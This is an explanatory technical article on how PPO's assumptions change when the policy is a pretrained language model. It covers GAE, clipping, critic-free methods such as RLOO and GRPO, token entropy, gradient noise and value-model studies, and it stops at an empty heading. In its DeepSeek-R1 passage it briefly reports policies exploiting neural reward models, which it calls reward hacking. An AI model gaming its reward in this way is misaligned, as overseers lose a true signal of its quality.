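# How pretrained language policies change the assumptions behind PPO

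## What was PPO designed for, and how is a language model fitted into it?

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a neural network by letting it act, scoring the outcome, and making the actions that scored well more likely. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari video games. In 2022 OpenAI reported using it to train GPT-3, a language model, to follow instructions. Many later efforts of that kind also started from PPO.

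A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and the model chooses each one from a fixed vocabulary of typically 30,000 to 250,000. Before reinforcement learning begins, the model has already learned to predict an enormous body of text, in a stage called pretraining, and it writes fluently. The robots trained with PPO began with random networks and could not walk. Most of PPO's parts address difficulties in that earlier setting, so whether a language model needs a given part depends on what that part was for.

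### The policy gradient

The policy is the network being trained. It gives each possible action $a$ in state $s$ a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ are the network's weights. The policy samples an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the environment gives back a reward $r_t$ and a new state, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. For each action, the learner then computes the return, $R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, by adding up the rewards from that step onward. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at most 1, can make later rewards count for less. Finally, the learner adjusts the weights to raise the log-probability of $a_t$ in proportion to the return, or to lower it if the return is negative.

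Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave this family of rules the name REINFORCE. In present-day notation the update is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R_t - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $b$ is a baseline, which can be zero for the moment. REINFORCE solved the problem that rewards usually come from something the learner cannot differentiate, such as a game or a human judge. The trick is the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, which turns the gradient of an expected reward into an average that sampling can estimate. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, goes through the derivation: the log-probability of an episode splits into one term for each choice by the policy and one for each transition of the environment, and the transition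 terms vanish because they do not depend on $\theta$. The learner therefore needs no model of how its world works. Williams also covered episodes of several steps with a single reward at the end, which happens to be the shape of most language-model training.

The estimate is noisy, though. Suppose every return in some task lies between 90 and 110. Each sampled action then gets a strong push upward, and the good ones win only because their pushes are slightly stronger, after a great many samples. Subtracting a baseline of 100 fixes this: actions that did worse than usual now become less probable at once. Provided $b$ does not depend on the sampled action, the expected gradient stays the same, because

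$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\, b\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

What counts as usual differs from state to state. A robot in mid-stride can expect more reward than one already toppling. Actor-critic methods therefore train a value function $V(s)$, the critic, to predict the return from each state. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used that prediction as the baseline, so that $R_t - V(s_t)$ estimates the advantage

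$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state.

Even then the return carries the luck of every later action. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, observed that the variance grows with the length of the task, since the effect of one action mixes with the effects of those before and after it. Their remedy was to let the critic stand in for part of the future. The shortest version looks at one reward and then trusts the critic for the rest:

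$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

This quantity has little noise but is wrong wherever the critic is wrong. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) blends it with longer looks ahead:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

At $\lambda = 0$, only the one-step estimate remains. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the full sampled return minus $V(s_t)$. The critic's errors then no longer bias the gradient, but the estimate has all the noise of the sampled return. The GAE paper treats bias as more dangerous than noise, because more samples reduce noise, while a biased gradient can lead to a poor solution even with unlimited data. It still recommends values of $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, accepting a little bias for much less noise.

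### Clipping and the entropy bonus

A plain policy gradient uses each batch of experience for one update and then discards it. PPO's designers wanted several updates from the same batch. After the first of them, however, the data come from a policy that no longer exists, and the learner has to correct for the difference with the probability ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

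where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that gathered the batch.

Maximising the average of $\rho_t \hat A_t$ with no further restraint goes badly. Nothing stops the optimiser from driving the ratio far from 1 on the strength of a few samples, into a region where the old data are no longer a reliable guide. An earlier method, trust region policy optimization, prevented this with a hard limit on how far the new policy's distributions could diverge from the old policy's. It worked, but it was complicated to implement and did not suit networks in which policy and critic share weights. PPO puts the restraint into the objective itself:

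$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\min\!\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\right].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops increasing for an action with a positive advantage once its probability has risen by a fifth, and for an action with a negative advantage once its probability has fallen by a fifth. Taking the minimum matters when an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction. If an action with a positive advantage has become less probable, the unclipped term applies and the gradient raises its probability again. Clipping only removes the incentive to move the ratio further, so updates driven by other samples can still push it outside the clipping range.

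The full objective adds two terms:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\!\left[L^{\text{CLIP}}_t - c_1\big(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)^2 + c_2\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t)\right].$$

The squared error trains the critic. The last term is the entropy bonus, where $S[\pi_\theta](s) = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. The bonus is meant to keep the policy from settling too early on mediocre deterministic behavior. Mnih and colleagues found that this improved exploration, and they credited the idea to Williams and Peng in 1991.

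### The robots and games of 2017

Schulman and colleagues ran their main comparison on seven small robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, including Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The policy was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. It output the mean of a normal distribution for each continuous control, and sampling from that distribution made attempts differ. Each run lasted a million timesteps, with ten passes over every batch and no entropy bonus. Scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1.

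Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82 on average, compared with 0.76 for tighter clipping at 0.1 and 0.70 for looser clipping at 0.3. The best variants that replaced clipping with a penalty on divergence from the old policy scored 0.72 with a fixed coefficient and 0.74 with an adaptive one. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, below the random starting point, though it was negative only because of a very low score on HalfCheetah. With only three random seeds per task, these results support limiting the update much more strongly than they support choosing clipping over a penalty.

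The same paper trained a simulated humanoid to run, steer and get up off the ground while cubes pelted it, this time with fifteen passes per batch. It also tested PPO on 49 Atari games, where the policy chooses from at most 18 discrete joystick actions. The Atari runs used three passes per batch, an initial clip range of 0.1 that shrank to zero over training, and an entropy coefficient of 0.01. PPO had the highest average reward over all of training in 30 games, compared with 18 for its strongest rival, ACER. Over the last hundred episodes, ACER led in 28 games and PPO in 19, so PPO stood out on Atari more for fast learning than for final skill.

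The algorithm and its tests together rest on four assumptions:

1. There is nothing worth keeping at the start. The initial policy is random, and no term in the objective ties later policies to it. The only anchor is the policy that gathered the latest batch, and that anchor moves after every iteration.
2. Returns are noisy. Hundreds of later actions can blur the effect of one, which is why PPO pays for a critic, a discount of 0.99 and a GAE setting of $\lambda = 0.95$.
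3. Updates can be destructive. Several passes over one batch, with large networks and few samples, can leave the policy worse than before it learned anything.
4. Randomness is enough for exploration. The policy finds better behaviour because it sometimes acts differently by chance, and the entropy bonus keeps that chance alive.

Even in the 2017 experiments, these assumptions did not hold equally well. The robot tasks did not use the entropy bonus. In the Atari game Venture, PPO and the two algorithms compared with it all scored zero, and in Montezuma's Revenge PPO averaged 42 points, compared with thousands in many other games. Both games are known for rewards that random play almost never reaches.

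### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

PPO's formulas can be used outside robotics because they require only the parts of a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions: states, actions, transitions and rewards. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how text generation supplies them. The state is the prompt together with whatever the model has written so far. The action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the text deterministically, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The reward is usually zero until the response is complete, when the model receives a single score. Because responses have finite length, practitioners commonly set $\gamma = 1$.

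For example, a prompt might ask for 17 × 3, and the model might sample the response "It is 51" followed by an end-of-text marker. An automatic checker gives the correct answer a reward of 1. The critic's predictions below are invented for illustration.

| Token sampled | Critic's prediction before it | One-step estimate $\delta_t$ | GAE advantage ($\lambda = 0.95$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
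| is | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 51 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| end marker | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first two tokens don't help the critic predict whether the answer will be right. Once the model generates "51", the critic's prediction rises from 0.60 to 0.95, and the one-step estimate gives that token nearly all the credit. GAE with $\lambda = 0.95$ spreads the credit almost evenly over the earlier tokens too, because over so few steps it hardly differs from using the final reward. PPO then raises the probability of each token in its own context. If "51" had probability 0.60 when the model sampled it, a clip range of 0.2 removes the incentive to raise it above 0.72 on this batch.

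One can also treat the whole response as a single action. Lambert does this when he contrasts standard reinforcement learning with preference training, where he describes an episode as often having a single step. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a REINFORCE update that gives every token the same advantage is identical whether the action is a token or the whole response. The updates differ when a critic assigns different advantages to different tokens, or when PPO clips each token's ratio separately.

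### Where the reward comes from, and how to do without a critic

Text generation has no built-in score to use as a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to the same prompt, and a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict which response they would prefer. Its output serves as the reward. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead uses an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or a program passes its tests. According to Lambert, Tülu 3 used RLVR as a small final stage on about 10,000 prompts, and DeepSeek R1 then made it the central stage of training for a reasoning model.

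A text environment also allows something that a robot in the middle of a stumble does not. The learner can return to the same prompt and sample as many responses as it likes, and their average reward is a baseline that needs no second network. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples $K$ responses and compares each one with the average of the others:

$$A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \ne k} R_i.$$

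RLOO leaves a response's own reward out of the baseline for that response, so the baseline does not depend on the action being evaluated. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) lists two benefits of RLOO: the advantage estimate is unbiased, and no critic has to be held in memory. *Back to Basics* (2024) introduced RLOO to RLHF and argued that PPO's complexity is unnecessary for a pretrained model.

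Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, keeps PPO's ratio and clipping but drops the critic, which, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), is typically as large as the policy itself. For a group of $G$ responses to one prompt, its usual advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

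Suppose the model answers the multiplication question four times and gets it right twice. Under RLOO, each correct response has an advantage of $1 - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}$ and each wrong one $-\tfrac{2}{3}$. Under GRPO, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are $+1$ and $-1$. Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage, whether it is "It" or "51". Yang and colleagues report that policy gradients without a critic dominate current practice.

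### InstructGPT's version of PPO

InstructGPT came before that shift and used the full PPO algorithm, including the critic. To build it, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations by human labellers. They then trained a reward model on the labellers' rankings of four to nine responses per prompt, and ran PPO against that reward model with a small per-token penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model. They called the environment a "bandit environment", meaning a one-step problem in which the model receives a prompt, responds and gets a score, which ends the episode.

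| Setting | MuJoCo robots, 2017 | Atari games, 2017 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Random network | Random network | GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning |
| Starting critic | Random network | Random network | The reward model |
| Clip range $\varepsilon$ | 0.2 | 0.1, shrinking to 0 | 0.2 |
| Passes over each batch | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Minibatch | 64 timesteps | 256 timesteps | 64 responses |
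| Discount $\gamma$ | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |

InstructGPT's training used the same clip range as the robot experiments, but it made only one pass over each batch of 512 responses, split into eight minibatches. On the first minibatch, the policy being trained was still identical to the one that had sampled the responses, so every ratio equaled 1 and clipping could affect only the other seven minibatches. In the MuJoCo experiments, the policy trained on each timestep ten times, so it had far more room to drift from the policy that had produced the data.

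The critic also starts out partly trained. When it is initialised from the reward model, it can already tell good responses from bad ones, though it still has to learn to predict the score from an unfinished text. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter critic for all three policy sizes, so their largest policy, at 175 billion parameters, learned from a critic about a thirtieth of its size. They did this partly because 175-billion-parameter reward models were less stable to train, which made them poor starting points for a critic, and would have required much more compute.

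InstructGPT sampled at temperature 1 to get varied responses. Temperature sharpens or flattens the model's distribution before sampling, and a value of 1 leaves it unchanged, so the variation came from the uncertainty GPT-3 still had after pretraining and fine-tuning. The full run produced 256,000 responses to about 31,000 distinct prompts, over 500 rounds of sampling and updating with 512 responses each. By comparison, training on a single Atari game in the 2017 PPO tests took ten million timesteps.

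## How much does pretraining narrow the policy, and does that make gradients less noisy?

InstructGPT's training relied on the uncertainty that GPT-3 still had after fine-tuning, but fine-tuned models have little uncertainty about most tokens. *Back to Basics* measured this in a Llama model with a 32,000-token vocabulary, fine-tuned on dialogues. After the first token of a response, the model put about 60% of its probability on a single token at each step and more than 90% on the top 16. The top 64 held little more. The paper argued that REINFORCE had failed on text in earlier work because those policies started out random or weak. It also argued that a strong starting policy makes destructively noisy updates unlikely, so reducing noise isn't worth the added bias. Its comparison of algorithms supported this.

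### Measurements on reasoning models

Current reasoning models write much longer responses than that Llama model, and their certainty varies widely from token to token. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected over a million tokens that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. For 50.64% of the tokens, entropy was below 0.01, meaning the top token held at least about 99.9% of the probability. Only 20% of the tokens had entropy above 0.672, which is roughly the entropy of an even choice between two tokens. The near-certain tokens were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. The uncertain ones included "wait", "however" and "suppose", where the reasoning can change direction.

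Other models show the same pattern. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) analysed 45.9 million tokens from three sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and found that the 60% with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. *DLER* (2025) found a similar skew in DeepSeek-R1-7B and in two models trained further to reason more briefly. Wang and colleagues point out that the normal distributions used in classic robot control, by contrast, usually have a preset spread, so the policy is about equally random in every state.

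Pretraining does most of the narrowing. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured a "branching factor", the exponential of the average entropy per token, which is in effect the number of choices at each step. For a random network it would be close to the size of the vocabulary, which is tens of thousands of tokens. On a story-writing task, one base model (pretrained but not yet fine-tuned) had a branching factor of 4.05. Supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 2.35, and PPO to 2.17, so the two together removed roughly half of the choices left after pretraining. These figures leave out the least likely tokens, because the measurement sampled only from the top 90% of the probability.

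The branching factor also tends to fall as a response gets longer. To find out why, Yang, Li and Holtzman replaced the start of a response with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model wrote more of its own text. Unexpected feedback from an environment raised it too. A model that uses tools may therefore be less certain after a surprising result than when continuing its own text.

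### From concentration to gradient noise

The last layer of the network gives every vocabulary item a score $z_i$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. When the model samples token $y$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the logits is

$$\nabla_z \log p_y = e_y - p,$$

where $e_y$ is a one-hot vector, with 1 in the position of the sampled token and 0 everywhere else. A positive advantage pushes the sampled token's logit up and the other logits down in proportion to their probabilities. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, write the squared size of this vector as

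$$\|e_y - p\|^2 = 1 - 2p_y + \sum_i p_i^2.$$

The model samples token $y$ with probability $p_y$, so the average of $p_y$ is itself $\sum_i p_i^2$, and the expected squared size is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|e_y - p\|^2 = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2.$$

The vector $e_y - p$ averages to zero, so this quantity is also its variance, before the reward enters.

| Next-token distribution | $\sum p_i^2$ | Expected squared size |
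|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 32,000 tokens | 0.00003 | about 1 |
| 60% on the top token, 30% spread over the next 15, the rest thin | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 99% on the top token | 0.98 | 0.02 |

At the 60% that *Back to Basics* measured, a token is thus only a little over a third less noisy than a uniform random choice. The noise falls much further only when the model is nearly certain of the next token, and even then it comes in rare bursts. In the 99% case, the squared size is about 0.0001 when the model samples the top token and nearly 2 when it samples anything else.

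*How to Allocate, How to Learn* (2026) uses Jensen's inequality to show that the expected squared size is at most $1 - e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy. This bound is below 0.01 for the half of Qwen3-8B's tokens with entropy below 0.01. It rises to 0.49 at an entropy of 0.672 and can't exceed 1 for any token. Averaged over all tokens, the expected squared size is therefore at most about 0.35.

If most tokens carry so little gradient, training should work without many of them. Wang and colleagues tested this with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, by discarding the gradients of the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy. This raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 66.59 to 70.69 for a 32-billion-parameter model, but barely changed it for an 8-billion-parameter model (53.71 to 54.23). Training the 8-billion-parameter model on only the low-entropy 80% made it substantially worse.

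### Why long responses are noisy anyway

These terms add up across the tokens in a response. At 0.63 per token, a 60-token response totals 38 and a 10,000-token response totals 6,300. Even if the policy gave one token 99% probability at every step of the long response, the total would be about 200, five times that of the short response. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response, later raised to 65,536, so such lengths are realistic.

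The addition is exact in logit space because each token has its own logits, but all tokens share the network's weights, so the sum over weor weight gradients depends on assumptions. *Holder Policy Optimisation* (2026) derives it by assuming that the gradients of different tokens are orthogonal on average and equally large, and it describes the orthogonality as idealised. Li and colleagues show that the logit gradient is a good proxy for the last layer's gradient, which is the product of $e_y - p$ and a hidden vector that normalisation keeps at a nearly constant length. For the layers below, they assume that the network passes gradients back equally in all directions. The formula is therefore only a rough guide to noise across all the weights.

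The reward also affects gradient noise, because each update multiplies these vectors by $R - b$. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $q$, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the baseline $b$ is $q$. The average squared multiplier is then $q(1-q)$, which is 0.25 for a question the model gets right half the time, 0.09 at 90%, and zero for a question it always gets right. Without a baseline, the value at 90% would be 0.9, ten times as large. The same multiplier applies to every token in the response, including thousands that had no bearing on the answer.

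This noise can ruin a training run. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with responses of up to 8,192 tokens, sampling every response from the current policy. With the usual group-average baselines, the model improved for hundreds of steps, then the gradient surged and the model's scores collapsed. They then tried a baseline that gives more weight to responses with a larger accumulated squared gradient, which they estimated with the formula above. With this baseline, training stayed stable, and four responses per prompt worked about as well as 32.

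Length alone was a poor substitute for that estimate. Responses of the same length differed widely in accumulated squared gradient, and weighting by length led to early collapse.

Noise may not be the only cause of these failures. Li and colleagues' method also kept down the training–inference mismatch, the difference between the probabilities that the sampling and training software compute for the same weights. But directly correcting for the mismatch did not reliably stabilise training when the model used tools, which supports their view that variance was a separate problem. *Back to Basics* was right that a strong prior makes individual tokens less noisy, but its conclusion was based on dialogue and summarisation and does not hold for reasoning responses that run to thousands of tokens.

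### When reinforcement learning can start from a base model

A narrow policy is an advantage only if it assigns enough probability to responses worth reinforcing. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) skipped supervised fine-tuning and ran PPO directly on a pretrained model, using a reward model trained on human preferences. The policy lost much of its ability to model language, and its responses earned lower rewards than those of a policy that started from supervised fine-tuning. They concluded that RLHF needs the supervised stage. The critic's initialisation mattered much less, as training converged to similar results whether the critic started from the reward model or the fine-tuned language model.

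DeepSeek-R1-Zero later showed that this conclusion does not hold for all reinforcement learning on language models. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning. The reward came from rules that checked whether the answer was correct and the response followed a required format. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The two experiments differed in several ways, including the reward. A preference model is trained on reasonably fluent responses, so its scores are less reliable on text unlike its training data. Zheng and colleagues describe the KL penalty as partly a way to keep the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on. A base model that was never trained to hold a conversation can easily produce text outside that range. An answer checker avoids this problem because whether a number is correct doesn't depend on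 the style of the response. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training.

The two experiments also defined success differently. Zheng and colleagues wanted a good conversational assistant, whereas R1-Zero's reward covered only correctness and format. R1-Zero would not have been a clear success by the standards of the 2023 experiment either. Its responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single response, and it scored 46.6 on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions, compared with 83.3 for the finished DeepSeek-R1.

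The starting models also differed greatly. Zheng and colleagues used models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, a large share of them mathematics and code. Some of the web pages in that data contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

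A test with a weaker model suggests that a reliable reward is not enough. When Wang and colleagues applied DAPO with a correctness check to the Llama-3.1-8B base model, the model solved only about 1% of the training problems and often repeated the same words early in training. They had to fine-tune it on 10,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B before applying DAPO.

With group baselines, the starting success rate strongly affects how many prompts the model can learn from. If all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. R1-Zero's training sampled 16 responses per question. If the success rate were 15.6% on every question, about 93% of groups would contain at least one correct response, compared with about 15% if it were 1%. These percentages are illustrative because real questions vary in difficulty, but a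 policy that chose tokens at random would have almost no correct proofs to learn from.

For the finished DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek brought supervised fine-tuning back. It first trained the model on thousands of conversational demonstrations, which weakened its reasoning somewhat. An early version followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored 59.0% on AIME, well below R1-Zero's 77.9%. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, followed by more supervised fine-tuning. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to exploit flaws in the reward model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) argues that preference rewards became feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning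 solid.

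## Is a learned value function still worth its cost?

DeepSeek trained R1 without a critic, as most reinforcement learning on language models now does. Part of the reason is the memory and compute a critic needs. The networks used for robots in 2017 were so small that a critic needed very little of either, but a language model's critic is usually about as large as the policy. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory for a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimiser at 112 gigabytes. PPO also has to run the critic over every response and train it on every batch.

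Whether a critic is worth training depends on how noisy the returns are, whether the critic can learn to predict them, and what else the same compute could be used for. People arguing about critics often treat evidence on one of these points as if it settled the others.

### The case against the critic

In PPO, a critic supplies the baseline and, when λ is below 1, its predictions also replace part of the future reward. Only this second use, called bootstrapping, lets the critic's errors bias the gradient. *Back to Basics* argued that accepting this bias to reduce variance is worthwhile in an unpredictable environment but has no benefit when a pretrained policy already makes returns stable.

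The paper tested this by running PPO on Llama-7B with λ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, using Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues. Reward was highest at λ = 1, where PPO does not bootstrap, and fell steadily as λ decreased.

A second experiment compared whole algorithms on HH and on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarise. The table gives the percentage of each model's responses that GPT-4 preferred to reference responses.

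| Method | Use of a critic | TL;DR, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Pythia-6.9B | HH, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Baseline and bootstrapping | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Baseline only | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with the average of past rewards as baseline | None | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | None | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | None | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

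RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10.3 and 14.5 points in two comparisons and by 32.1 points on HH with Llama. In that last setting, vanilla policy gradient, which still trains a critic but uses it only as a baseline, beat PPO by 20.3 points. Replacing that critic with the running average of all past rewards, a single number, made no model worse. The learned baseline therefore didn't help here, which may be because the returns needed no better prediction or because this critic predicted them badly. The λ test is ambiguous in the same way, because relying on a critic hurts both when there is little noise to remove and when the critic is poor.

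The λ values were also far apart. With λ = 0.95, the final reward reaches the first token of a 50-token response with a weight of about 0.08, and with λ = 0.5 that weight is practically zero, so updates to the early tokens depended almost entirely on the critic. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) raise this objection in *LE CRITIQUE* against several comparisons, including the one in *Back to Basics* and DeepSeek's test of 0.95 against 1. They tried λ = 0.999888, which preserves about 40% of the reward's weight at the first token of an 8,192-token response. On a mixture of reasoning puzzles, it did clearly better than λ = 1. The result covers only one set of tasks and two random seeds, but it contradicts the idea that any bootstrapping hurts a pretrained policy.

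The PPO result on HH with Llama is also open to doubt. The PPO model's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39.1 for the vanilla policy gradient and 60.6 for RLOO with four responses. When asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model answered in one sentence that stretching can cause soreness or injury. The RLOO model also explained the cause and advised stretching gradually. GPT-4 judged which response was more helpful, so a model whose answers had shrunk to one line was bound to lose. This collapse in length may well mean that the PPO run was poorly tuned. On TL;DR, which calls for short answers, PPO trailed by much less.

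*Back to Basics* shows that a simple method can beat a particular PPO setup when models of about 7 billion parameters generate responses of a few dozen tokens.

### What an accurate critic could remove

With a pass-or-fail reward and a perfect baseline, the average squared advantage on a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$. RLOO has to estimate $p$ from the other $K-1$ responses, and the sampling error of that estimate raises the figure to

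$$p(1-p)\left(1 + \frac{1}{K-1}\right).$$

With eight responses per prompt, the group average's error is only 14% above the minimum, so a critic could estimate a prompt's difficulty only slightly better.

A critic can help more within a response, because the chance of success changes as the model writes and the critic can track it. Suppose the model solves a problem half the time, and its response is 1,000 tokens long. At token 300 it chooses a method, after which its chance of success is either 95% or 5%. A group baseline leaves an average squared advantage of at least 0.25 on every token. A perfect critic leaves 0.25 on the first 300 tokens and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 on the other 700, or 0.108 on average. If the tokens' own gradients are equally large, the critic removes more than half of the noise, mostly from tokens written after the outcome was nearly settled.

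Methods without a critic can work despite this noise because their average update already points the right way. For a token chosen in state $s_t$, the expected REINFORCE update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big|\,s_t\big] = \sum_a Q(s_t,a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t).$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of the state's value with respect to the policy's choice in that state, with later behaviour held fixed. The learner never computes $Q$, but the final reward is an unbiased sample of it. Within a single response, GRPO gives a decisive token and a trivial one the same advantage. Over many responses, the trivial token appears about as often in wrong answers as in right ones, so the updates that raise and lower its probability cancel out.

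On this value-gradient account, a critic used only as a baseline can speed up learning by reducing noise, but it can't help the policy learn anything that it wouldn't eventually learn with REINFORCE. If the noise were already negligible, better value estimates would make no difference.

### Sampling the values directly

VinePPO allows a test of that prediction because it estimates values without a critic. At the end of each reasoning step, the policy generates $K$ continuations from that point, which is possible because a text environment can restart from any prefix. Their average reward estimates the chance of success. The advantage of a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it, and every token in the step receives that advantage. VinePPO uses the continuations only to estimate values and does not train the policy on them.

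The expected gradient is the same for any number of continuations $K \geq 1$, but a larger $K$ makes the value estimates less noisy. When Kazemnejad and colleagues raised $K$ from 1 to 3 to 9 for a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the MATH benchmark, accuracy improved each time. The policy gradient was right on average in all three runs, so the gain came from the reduced noise.

With $K = 9$, VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of simpler school problems, for both the 1.1-billion-parameter model and DeepSeekMath 7B. The extra sampling made each iteration up to five times slower for the small model and up to twice as slow for the large one. Even with settings tuned for PPO, VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of PPO's time for the small model and two thirds for the large one.

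Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether PPO's critic gave its highest score to the best of five possible next steps from the same point. They identified the best step by estimating each one's value from 256 continuations. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance.

This critic looked well trained by the usual measure, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in rewards that its predictions capture. It scored between 0.7 and 0.9. But a critic can score well by recognising hard problems and failing responses, without identifying which step made the difference. The group average already reflects which problems are hard. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that GRPO and RLOO lose so little by dropping the critic because it was hardly assigning credit.

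### Better training for the same critic

The first attempts to fix the critic in 2025 kept its ordinary form and changed how it was trained. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes VC-PPO as addressing two faults. First, a critic initialized from a model trained for another task gives biased values early on, so VC-PPO trains it on responses from the frozen starting policy before the policy begins to learn. Second, the weight of the final reward shrinks with distance from the end of the response. With λ = 0.95, it is about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ a thousand tokens earlier, so VC-PPO trains the critic with λ = 1.

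VAPO extends this recipe. It uses one λ for the critic's training targets and another for the policy's advantages, and it adjusts the policy's λ to the response length. It also adds a loss on correct responses.

Later tests by other groups found little benefit from the full VC-PPO or VAPO recipe. Shan and colleagues found that VC-PPO averaged 50.39% on six mathematics benchmarks, while GRPO averaged 50.22%. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran VAPO on two Qwen3 base models. On the 4-billion-parameter model, VAPO scored 32.0% and plain PPO 34.6%. On the 8-billion-parameter model, VAPO scored 37.6% and plain PPO 37.5%. These results are weak evidence against VAPO, because researchers who run a rival method as a baseline may not get its best performance. But they do suggest that pretraining the critic and fixing λ do not solve a more basic problem.

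### Why critics miss what happens within a response

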